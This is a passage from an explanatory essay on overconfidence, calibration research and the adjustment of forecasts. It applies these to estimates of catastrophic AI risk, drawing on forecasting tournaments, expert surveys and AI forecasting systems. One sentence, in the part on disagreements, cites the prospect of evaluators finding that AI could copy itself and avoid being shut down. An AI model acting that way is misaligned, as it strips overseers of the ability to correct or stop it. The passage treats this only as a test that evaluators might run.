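Critics had already replied that random questions are simply easier. To check, Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of selected and random questions, matched so that people got 65% right on each. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the random ones. Selection therefore seems to explain about half of the overconfidence on hard questions. The other half needs another explanation, which could still be noise.

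Brenner and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a representative sample of knowledge, since nobody can list all the questions in a field. They prefer to study predictions about questions that arise naturally. Economists forecasting recessions and amateur bridge players predicting whether they will make their contracts have both been overconfident, even though nobody had picked those questions to fool them.

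### Hard quizzes and bad luck

People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Some of this effect comes from the arithmetic of the confidence scale rather than from how people think, perhaps by not adjusting enough for difficulty. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a group that gets half the answers right can't be underconfident, and a group that gets everything right can't be overconfident.

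Luck adds to this, as an example from Juslin and colleagues shows. Four people each know enough to get 75% right in the long run, and each is 75% confident. On one quiz, two of them score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky pair look five points underconfident and the unlucky pair five points overconfident. A graph of overconfidence against score would show a perfect hard-easy effect, although all four are perfectly calibrated.

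The remedy is to split the questions, using one half to measure their difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both measures. Juslin and colleagues applied this to 17 of their own randomly drawn question sets and also corrected for response errors at the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, each ten-point drop in accuracy came with 6.3 points more overconfidence. Afterward, it came with 2 points more, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They caution that the two corrections rest on assumptions whose errors could add up.

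Brenner and colleagues cite about 25 randomly drawn question sets. The five hardest all produced overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and the four easiest all produced underconfidence, averaging 5 points. But these are raw comparisons, so this problem could affect them too. The hard-easy effect is therefore weak support for arguing that Ana and Ben must be about as overconfident as people get because predicting the fate of humanity is about as hard as questions get.

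### The same belief, asked for in different ways

Overprecision is worst when people give ranges, and the wording of the request also matters most then. A researcher who wants someone's 80% range for the length of the Nile can ask for the range directly, or can ask for one length that the Nile has a 90% chance of exceeding and another that it has a 90% chance of being shorter than. A consistent person would give the same two numbers either way.

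*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts an experiment in which Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found more overconfidence when people gave a range directly than when they gave its lower and upper bounds separately. In one such comparison, 39% of the direct 80% ranges contained the truth, compared with 57% of the ranges built from separate bounds. Soll and Klayman suggested that answering two questions makes people search their knowledge twice.

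In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked people for a full probability distribution. They divided all the possible answers into intervals, such as 40 to 49 degrees and 50 to 59 degrees, and had people give each interval a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from those probabilities.

| Quantity estimated | Direct 90% ranges containing the truth | Ranges from full distributions containing the truth |
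| --- | --- | --- |
| High temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The same 103 people answered in both formats in the Pittsburgh experiment, and their judgments about the same quantity were either clearly overprecise or almost perfectly calibrated, depending on how the researchers asked. Asking for full distributions did not improve their central guesses. Asking for each bound separately, which had helped Soll and Klayman's subjects, worked no better here than asking for a range directly.

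In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) suspected that people asked to spread probability across eight empty boxes might feel obliged to put a little in most of them. This would widen the calculated range even if they thought some of those outcomes were impossible. The more obvious explanation is that giving a full distribution makes people consider outcomes they would have overlooked, and so makes them less sure.

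Hu and Simmons ran ten studies in which people predicted things such as football scores or other people's preferences. Some participants then filled in a probability distribution, and everyone rated their confidence in their original prediction on the same scales. Hu and Simmons expected the distributions to lower confidence, but they usually raised it, apparently because spreading probability around a best guess reminded people why they had made that guess.

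One of these studies also offered football fans a small bet. They could keep a 20-cent bonus, or risk it for 40 cents if their predicted score was within five points of the real one. The width of a fan's directly stated 90% range was almost uncorrelated with whether they took the bet (−0.05). Simple ratings of confidence had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.28. This suggests that a narrow range is weak evidence that the person who gave it feels sure.

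People's beliefs are sometimes too spread out. *Wide of the Mark* reports tests in which people's distributions were systematically too wide. The tests used chance events with known probabilities, so the researchers could see how wide the distributions should have been. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of heads will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and someone with this bias would assign more than 4% probability to results outside that range. Widening that person's estimates would make the estimates less accurate.

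### Are narrow ranges a mistake?

Two philosophers have defended as sensible the narrow ranges people give when a psychologist asks for a range they are 90% sure of. In everyday conversation, people trade accuracy for informativeness. If someone asks for the population of the United Kingdom, "between 60 and 80 million" is a more useful answer than "between 1 million and 1 billion", even though it is more likely to be wrong. People may well make the same trade when asked for a 90% range, a request hardly anyone meets outside a laboratory.

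This would explain why people give ranges of much the same width whether researchers ask for 75% or 99% confidence, and why, after giving ten 90% ranges, they estimate that about six contain the truth. The theory also predicts that asking for each bound separately will reduce overprecision. "50 million" is just as definite a lower bound as "60 million", so narrowing the range would not make the answer more informative. In simulations, guessers with perfectly calibrated beliefs still give badly overprecise ranges once they care moderately about being informative.

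One objection is that the researcher asked for 90% ranges and the subjects didn't give them. If they understood the request and had a reason to get it right, the fact that their habit works well in conversation is no excuse. The defenders answer that experiments rarely give subjects such a reason, and that doing so is surprisingly hard. If researchers pay for every range that contains the truth, subjects should make their ranges enormous. If they pay for being right exactly nine times in ten, subjects can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it leaves open when a reasonable person should drop the habit, and the defenders admit that they have no theory of this yet.

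*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test that doesn't use ranges. If the penalty for guessing too high is larger than the penalty for guessing too low, you should lower your guess, and the less you know, the more you should lower it. The size of the adjustment therefore shows how precise people think their knowledge is. People adjusted less than their actual knowledge warranted. A preference for informative ranges can't easily explain this result, which is probably the best reason to think that some overprecision is real.

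The defense would not help Ana or Ben much anyway, because each has given a probability for a yes-or-no event. In the philosophers' sense, "99%" is no more informative than "60%", since each rules out every other percentage. Informativeness is a reason to discount the range experiments, such as Alpert and Raiffa's, as evidence against Ana and Ben, but it is no reason to discount the quiz answers that people called certain and got wrong.

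### Correcting a number without blaming the judge

Brenner and colleagues imagine a client whose lawyer says that the chance of winning a case is 99%. The client later learns that the lawyer is right only 75% of the time when saying "99%". The lawyer may reason badly, speak carelessly, or use "99%" to mean "pretty good", but the client doesn't need to know which. If the next case is like the earlier ones, the client should treat "99%" as 75%.

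Carla's listeners are in the same position, so they should treat her "90%" as 82%, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs. But if Carla lowered her own 90% beliefs to 82% because of the calibration research, she would be replacing correct beliefs with incorrect ones. She needs to state her beliefs more carefully, perhaps by writing down each estimate twice and checking any pairs that differ.

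The 82% also depends on the mix of events she judges. Suppose she faces 10,000 events with a 50% chance instead of 1,000, and everything else stays the same. She says 90% for 2,000 of them, and 1,000 of those happen. Together with the 720 from before, that makes 1,720 out of 2,800, so the events she gives 90% happen only 61% of the time. If there were no 50% events, the events she gives 90% would happen 90% of the time. Her beliefs are equally good in all three cases and her slips follow the same pattern, but the right correction ranges from nothing to 29 points.

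The experiments with real people have the same limitation. Someone who learned from Gigerenzer's general-knowledge quiz to treat "100% sure" as 72% would badly misjudge the same students' answers about the random cities, where the right figure was 91%. A factor for widening ranges that people state directly would widen ranges that come from full distributions too much. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes the psychologist Jon Baron as saying that "no mathematical method of fixing" the overconfidence of ranges "will work consistently", though he thinks some psychological interventions might help a lot.

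To correct Ana's 99% in this way, a listener would need to work out the size of the correction from a set of past judgments about questions like hers. Knowing that people in general are overconfident would not be enough.

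## Tests of adjusting forecasts toward or away from the extremes

Several groups of researchers have used large sets of past forecasts with known outcomes to work out corrections, and not all of these move forecasts toward the middle. Averages of many people's forecasts usually become more accurate when they are moved closer to 0% or 100%. Individual forecasts sometimes need to be less extreme and sometimes more extreme, and it is hard to tell which before the outcome is known.

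### The recalibration function

Most of these tests use some version of one formula. If p is the probability a forecaster states and t is the corrected probability, then

logit(t) = γ × logit(p) + τ.

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Researchers choose the numbers gamma (γ) and tau (τ) so that the corrected forecasts fit what happened. The corrected odds are the stated odds raised to the power γ, then multiplied by e^τ.

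The parameter γ controls how extreme the forecasts are. When τ is zero, a γ below 1 moderates forecasts by moving them toward 50%, and a γ above 1 extremizes them by moving them away from 50%. The parameter τ raises or lowers all the forecasts together, which helps when forecasters too often expect events that don't happen.

| Stated probability | γ = 0.5, τ = 0 | γ = 2, τ = 0 | γ = 1, τ = −0.69 |
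| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (Ben) | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 0.28% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
| 99% (Ana) | 90.9% | 99.99% | 98.0% |

Unless γ is 1, the formula leaves exactly one probability between 0% and 100% unchanged, the one whose log-odds equal τ/(1−γ). All other forecasts move toward or away from this anchor. Researchers often omit τ for simplicity, which makes 50% the anchor whether or not they have a reason to choose it.

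### Individuals often need opposite corrections

The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters about inflation, economic growth and unemployment. They answer by dividing 100% among ranges, such as inflation between 1.5% and 2%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, analyzed about 30,000 of these forecasts, which 99 experts made between 2001 and 2017. For each forecast, they found the γ that would have made it most accurate. In their version of the formula, a γ below 1 moves a forecast toward equal probabilities for all the ranges.

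The median γ was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment. So the typical expert was somewhat too confident about inflation and unemployment, and about right on growth. But the mean γ for each variable was between 5 and 7, because a minority of forecasts should have been far more confident than they were.

Two experts who forecast the same inflation figure in early 2001 needed opposite corrections. One thought a lower range most likely and gave the correct range only 30%. The best γ for that forecast was 0.62, which would have moderated it. The other expert gave the correct range 70%, and the best γ was 3.91, which would have raised that probability to 99%. Nobody could have known in 2001 which forecast to moderate and which to make more extreme.

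A correction is useful only if it works before the outcome is known, so Han and Budescu also tried taking γ from the latest earlier round of forecasts with known outcomes and applying it to individual forecasts in the next round. They refitted γ every quarter, so it could moderate forecasts in one quarter and extremize them in another. The table shows the average error before and after this correction, using a version of the Brier score that penalizes near misses less than larger ones.

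| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction cut the error by about a third for all three quantities and improved 79% of the individual forecasts. For later years, it either did not help or made forecasts worse. Growth forecasts for the year after next became almost 50% worse.

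One likely reason is that correcting a forecast for five years ahead requires forecasts made at least five years ago, and the economy may have changed a lot since then. By the same reasoning, correcting Ana's estimate for 2100 would require forecasts from about 1952.

In hindsight, long-range forecasts of inflation and growth needed less moderating on average (a higher γ) than short-range ones, while long-range forecasts of unemployment needed more. For unemployment forecasts five or six years ahead, the median best γ was zero, which amounts to discarding the forecast.

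### Why averages are too cautious

The average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, even if many of them are overconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to random error and missing information.

Random errors pull the average of several forecasts toward the middle because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 99 to 1, or 99%. One forecaster says 99%, another overstates the odds tenfold and says 99.9%, and a third understates them tenfold and says 90.8%. The two errors are equally large in log-odds, but the average of the three probabilities is 96.6%. The median is still 99%, and averaging the log-odds also gives 99%. This is why Baron and colleagues say that the problem doesn't affect medians and arguably doesn't affect average log-odds.

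An average of forecasts can be too moderate even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay close to their starting estimates, so their average does too, although the group as a whole has seen much more of the evidence.

The course slides *Aggregating Forecasts* explain extremizing with a forecast about interest rates, and a variation on that example shows when extremizing works. Two analysts each start at even odds that the central bank will cut rates. Each then finds an official's statement of a kind that is four times as common before a cut as at other times. Each analyst's odds are now 4 to 1, or 80%, so their average is also 80%.

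If the statements came from two officials who reached their views independently, someone who had read both would multiply the odds by four twice and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremizing the average with a γ of 2 gives the same answer. But if both analysts read the same statement, they have only one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%. Extremizing with a γ of 2 would count that evidence twice. Most real groups are somewhere in between, with some evidence in common and some that only one member has.

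This may also be why experts' forecasts need less extremizing than other people's, as Baron and colleagues found and Han and Budescu report. Each expert already has more of the relevant information, so combining several experts' forecasts adds less.

### How well extremizing works

Han and Budescu also summarize a test from the US intelligence tournament that used a different team from Tetlock's. The researchers had forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on 176 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, such as a downgrade of Greek government debt. They fitted the formula to 90% of the questions and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this until every question had been used for testing. The gains therefore held on questions not used to fit the formula, though these came from the same tournament.

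| Method | Average Brier score | Improvement over a simple average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the forecasts, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate correction for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The correction in the top row raised averages above about 68% and lowered those below it, so it would have lowered even a forecast of 50%. It leaned toward "no" because it was fitted to questions about events that mostly never happened, and the volunteers had expected too many of them.

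The correction in the third row has a γ of 1.16 and a τ that roughly halves the odds. Applied to single forecasts, it would leave Ana at 99% and lower Ben from 0.1% to about 0.02%. Neither of them should use it, because the researchers chose those values to make the group's average accurate, not each member's forecast. The method also treats a forecast of 0% the same as Ben's 0.1%. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the researchers replaced volunteers' answers of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%.

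Corrections fitted to each person separately differed widely. The formula moderated some volunteers' forecasts, made others' more extreme, and left at least one person's almost unchanged. But fitting separate corrections barely improved the average score, and the single shared correction did better on 131 of the 176 questions. Many volunteers had answered too few questions for anyone to learn much about their forecasting.

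In other tests, averages also usually needed extremizing, but the amount varied. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method that averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a single factor, which is the same as γ with τ at zero. The method beat several common ways of combining forecasts when tested on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. A forum post also called *Aggregating forecasts* gives the paper's estimate of the best factor as between 1.161 and 3.921. An average of 80% would become 83% with the lowest factor in that range and 99.6% with the highest.

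Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, worried that a factor chosen in hindsight might suit only the questions it came from. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had instead derived from theory the factor that does best in the worst case, under certain assumptions about how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Their factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches 1.73 for large groups. For one forecaster it is exactly 1, so it would not change Ana's or Ben's estimate.

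Sevilla tried this on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. It improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, a gain of about 4%, much smaller than in the tournament. A skeptic repeatedly fitted an extremizing factor to the last 100 Metaculus questions and used it on later ones, and found that it did about as well as not extremizing. The same skeptic suggested that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's forecasts, since they then have less independent information. One of the two theorists similarly told Sevilla in a reply that the more closely forecasters agree, the less anyone should extremize, because close agreement suggests that they know the same things.

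### Extremizing requires a known prior

So far the examples have moved forecasts away from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) gives the more exact rule, which is to move an average directly away from the prior, meaning the probability that the forecasters shared before they got their separate evidence. If the prior is b, the formula becomes

logit(t) = logit(b) + γ × [logit(p) − logit(b)].

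This is the earlier formula with τ = (1−γ) × logit(b), so the prior and γ together determine the right τ.

Adjusting a forecast from the wrong prior can move it in the wrong direction. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, consider forecasters with a shared prior of 70%. Suppose their separate evidence counts against the event and lowers their average forecast to 60%. Applying a γ of 2 from 50% raises that average to 69%, while applying it from 70% lowers the average to 49%.

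Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior by asking people for their own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's. People whose evidence has moved them above the prior expect others' forecasts to be lower than their own, and people below it expect them to be higher, so the prior should be the forecast at which people expect others to agree with them. Peker and Wilkening report better calibration with this method than with several alternatives across 910 tasks, including science statements, artwork prices and trivia about American football. The method assumes that everyone started from the same prior, which is much less plausible for the future of AI than for artwork prices.

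Sevilla also improved the score from 0.111 to 0.106 by using a better prior, extremizing away from 36% instead of 50%, because about 36% of the Metaculus questions had resolved as "yes". This slightly overstates the method's benefit, since Sevilla took the 36% from the same questions. Extremizing isn't always right, even with good data. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017) derived the best ways to combine forecasts under their own models and found that these do not always make the average more extreme.

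Suppose someone who has read about the tournament applies it to AI. A panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and averages are usually too timid, so this person doubles the log-odds. The odds go from 1 to 19 to 1 to 361, and the estimate falls to 0.28%. Using a γ of 2 with other priors gives very different answers:

| Assumed prior | A 5% average becomes |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.28% |
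| 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 21.5% |

If the panel began at 1%, its members' evidence raised its estimate fivefold, and extremizing should raise that estimate further. Extremizing can therefore produce a negligible probability of catastrophe or one above 20%, depending on the panel's prior, which nobody has measured. The standard formula uses a prior of 50%, which here would assume that the panel initially thought catastrophe as likely as not.

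The γ of 2 is no better supported. It would be right for two forecasters with completely independent evidence, but people who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same arguments, watched the same systems improve and seen each other's estimates. If all their evidence is shared, the right γ is 1, and a 5% forecast should stay at 5% no matter how many of them agree on it.

### AI forecasters and AI advice

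According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from mid-2026, AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close in accuracy to tell apart, although there is less data on long-term and very unusual events. The right γ should be easier to find for an AI system than for a person, because the AI system can answer far more questions.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers usually test these systems on past events while trying to hide what happened next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily the answers leak. For example, one question from 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions that have already been resolved can work out that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions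 in one benchmark had a problem of this sort. Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" on pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the attack on the Capitol was in 2021.

Leaks like these could distort a correction. A system that picks up hints about the answers but still gives cautious probabilities will look underconfident, and a γ fitted to the test would then push its real forecasts too close to 0 or 1. Extremizing can also score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could answer every question related to an election as if one candidate were certain to win. Half the time it would get an excellent score and probably beat a forecaster that reported its uncertainty more honestly.

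Averaging forecasts from several AI systems doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence either. In the essay's example, two systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8% that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in short-range forecasting tournaments) gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but the two systems may have drawn on many of the same websites, and companies usually build such forecasters on top of a few well-known models. Doubling the log-odds of the AI average would bring it below 1%, and there is little reason to think the two forecasts had enough independent evidence behind them to justify that.

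*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) applied the recalibration formula to both an AI system and people, and the two needed opposite corrections. The task was to look at pictures of white blood cells and give the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The AI system classified 94% of them correctly, but its developers had trained it on human probability judgments, so its probabilities were too moderate for its accuracy. Extremizing them cut its calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005 on the experiment's 300 images.

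The 300 human participants were novices and, unlike the AI system, were overconfident. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their probabilities were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The γ that would have corrected them was about 0.29, so a typical participant's 99% should have been about 80%. After practicing on 100 images with the correct answers, they judged another 100 and saw the AI system's verdict after each one. One group saw its original, cautious probabilities, another saw the extremized ones, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Then all of them judged new images without help.

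Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The γ needed to correct its members' probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so they were still too extreme, but much less so. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, which suggests that this group had learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells were hard to judge.

The improvement carried over to new images, but only within the same session, which took about an hour. The researchers had also told participants that half of the cells would be blasts, so moderating toward 50% moved their estimates toward the true base rate. Unlike these novices, Ana and Ben have no known base rate for AI catastrophe to moderate toward and no measured record of being too extreme about it.

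## What stated AI risk probabilities reveal about overprecision

Without a measured record, anyone who calls Ana or Ben overconfident has to find the evidence in the estimates themselves. This is harder than checking whether someone's range for the length of the Nile contains the true length, because a single probability for a single event has no such range. If humanity survives until 2100, that outcome will be consistent with both Ben's 0.1% and an estimate of 40%. A single credence can be overprecise only in the sense that the person is more certain than the evidence supports, and people who disagree about AI usually disagree about what the evidence supports.

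Critics therefore look for four indirect signs: an estimate is extreme, its range is narrow, the forecaster keeps it when challenged, or informed people's estimates differ so much that it is hard to believe they are all reasoning well. All four appear in studies of AI risk, but each can occur even when nobody has made a mistake.

### The 2022 tournament

Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It was organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers include Tetlock. The institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes this process as a way to reward people for improving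 other participants' accuracy as well as their own. Rewards for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate participants, so the institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what the other participants would forecast.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
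| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts were not a random sample of people who know these subjects. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long taken extinction risks seriously.

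### Extreme numbers

An extreme probability can be correct. The chance that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, which is very close to Ben's 0.1%. Someone who says 30% to be safe is badly wrong. They also can't give 30% to each of the other 1,023 possible sequences, because only one sequence will come up, so at most three can have a 30% chance. An extreme probability is a good reason to ask someone for their evidence, but it doesn't show that they have none.

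A probability of exactly 0% is the exception, because no evidence could raise the credence of someone who really held it. Between five and ten of the tournament's participants, depending on the question, put the chance of some form of human extinction at exactly 0%, and most of them were superforecasters. They may have been rounding, as Tetlock's experts had to on their scale from 0 to 10. If they meant it literally, they were overprecise, even if humanity survives to 2100.

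The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their answers show how much a questionnaire can affect how extreme people's estimates are. They first estimated each risk as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

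| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median probability for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In log-odds, it went from −3.9 to −17.2, a larger gap than the one between Ana and Ben.

Most of these people probably had no settled number in mind and picked one that looked small on the scale in front of them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were moderate on one form and overconfident on the other. 2% looks small on a percentage scale, and 1 in 30 million looks small after reading the examples about lightning and presidents. The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

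An institute employee, replying to readers of the announcement, doubted that the format had affected the tournament's participants as much, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it was a guess. A reader pointed out that even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% only a thousandfold, their estimate would be about 1 in 260,000.

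### Ranges around a probability

Some people put a range around their probability of AI catastrophe, such as 10%, give or take five points. It is unclear what would show that such a range is wrong, even if it sounds overconfidently narrow, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and we couldn't tell from either outcome whether the right probability was 12% or 30%. A critic can test the range only if the person means it as a prediction of something observable, such as the probability they will give after another year of evidence.

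Published ranges often describe something other than forecasters' own uncertainty. The tournament's 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' extinction forecast shows how precisely the institute measured the group's median. One reader of the announcement thought the interval surprisingly narrow, since its upper end was only twice its lower end. If dozens of people give similar round numbers, their median will be quite precise even if each of them is very unsure.

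Someone who gives a very small estimate must also give a narrow range, at least upward. Suppose Ben says 0.1% but thinks there is a 5% chance that a better analysis would put the risk at 10%. That possibility alone adds 0.5% (5% of 10%), so his overall estimate should be at least five times higher than the one he gave. To stick to 0.1%, he has to be nearly sure that a better analysis wouldn't put the risk that high. His confidence may well be unjustified, but a critic who has already objected to the 0.1% learns nothing new from the narrow range.

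### Arguments that moved almost nobody

Few people changed their minds about the risks during the tournament, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

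This could be stubbornness, but participants have offered more practical explanations. They argued mainly in written comments. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

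The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

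The two sides still hardly converged. The median skeptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. The worried side moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but in log-odds the shifts were 0.29 for the worried side and 0.18 for the skeptics, so the skeptics moved more than the percentage points suggest. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

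Whether the skeptics should have moved further depends on what they could have expected to learn. A calibrated person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, since otherwise they would already know which way to change it. So someone whose estimate is p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher estimate q. For Ben to reach 10%, the limit is 0.1/10, or 1 in 100. For Ana to come down to 50%, it is 1 in 50. People with extreme estimates will therefore look stubborn nearly all the time, whether or not their estimates are well founded. The worried participants had more reason to expect a change of mind, since by the same reasoning someone at 25% can allow up to a 75% chance that evidence will eventually bring them down to the skeptics' level.

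Refusing to change an estimate is a sign of overprecision when it comes after seeing evidence that is strong by the person's own standards. To find such evidence in advance, the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration like this would sway them.

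Even so, one of the best questions they found would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. Each side could watch AI develop until 2030 and stay close to its present estimate without being inconsistent, because the two sides disagree mainly about what happens later.

### How far apart calibrated people can be

Two calibrated people can disagree if they have seen different evidence, but extreme disagreements between them must be rare. Suppose Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated and answer thousands of yes-or-no questions. On some of these, Ana puts the probability of yes at 99% or more and Ben puts it at 0.1% or less. One of them is wrong each time. But Ana can be wrong in this way on at most 1% of all the questions, and Ben on at most 0.1%, so they can clash like this on at most 1.1% of them. If two people clash this starkly much more often than that,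 at least one of them is overprecise. A single clash is much weaker evidence, especially if people are discussing it because it is so unusual.

Two calibrated forecasters can differ far more often when their estimates are milder. If a quarter of the events in a set happen, someone who knows only that fraction says 25% every time, while someone who already knows the outcomes says nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Both are calibrated, yet for the three quarters of events that don't happen, their estimates are about 25% and about 0%, much like those of the two sides in the 2023 project.

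Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, and after eight weeks of exchanging arguments, a difference in information was no longer a good explanation for the gap between the skeptics' and the worried participants' forecasts. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

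Much of the disagreement between the skeptics and the worried participants was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including severe falls in population or well-being, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried participants 40%. A 30% median makes it odd to accuse the skeptics of being too sure that AI is safe.

People's general outlook also seems to affect their estimates. In the tournament, those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Evidence about AI can't explain this pattern, but beliefs about how easily humanity recovers from disasters could.

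AI researchers' estimates are even more spread out. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes 1,321 answers. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more. Some of that spread must come from the question, which has no deadline and doesn't define disempowerment.

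A group's average Brier score equals the score of its mean forecast plus the variance of the individual forecasts. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.053. If they had all given the group's mean of 16.2%, their average score would be better by 0.053 whether or not the catastrophe happens. So some of the group's error is avoidable, but the variance doesn't show who is making it or that anyone is too sure. If half of the researchers had said 30% and the other half 76%, the variance would be the same, and nobody's estimate would be extreme.

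### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now polls a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel's members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

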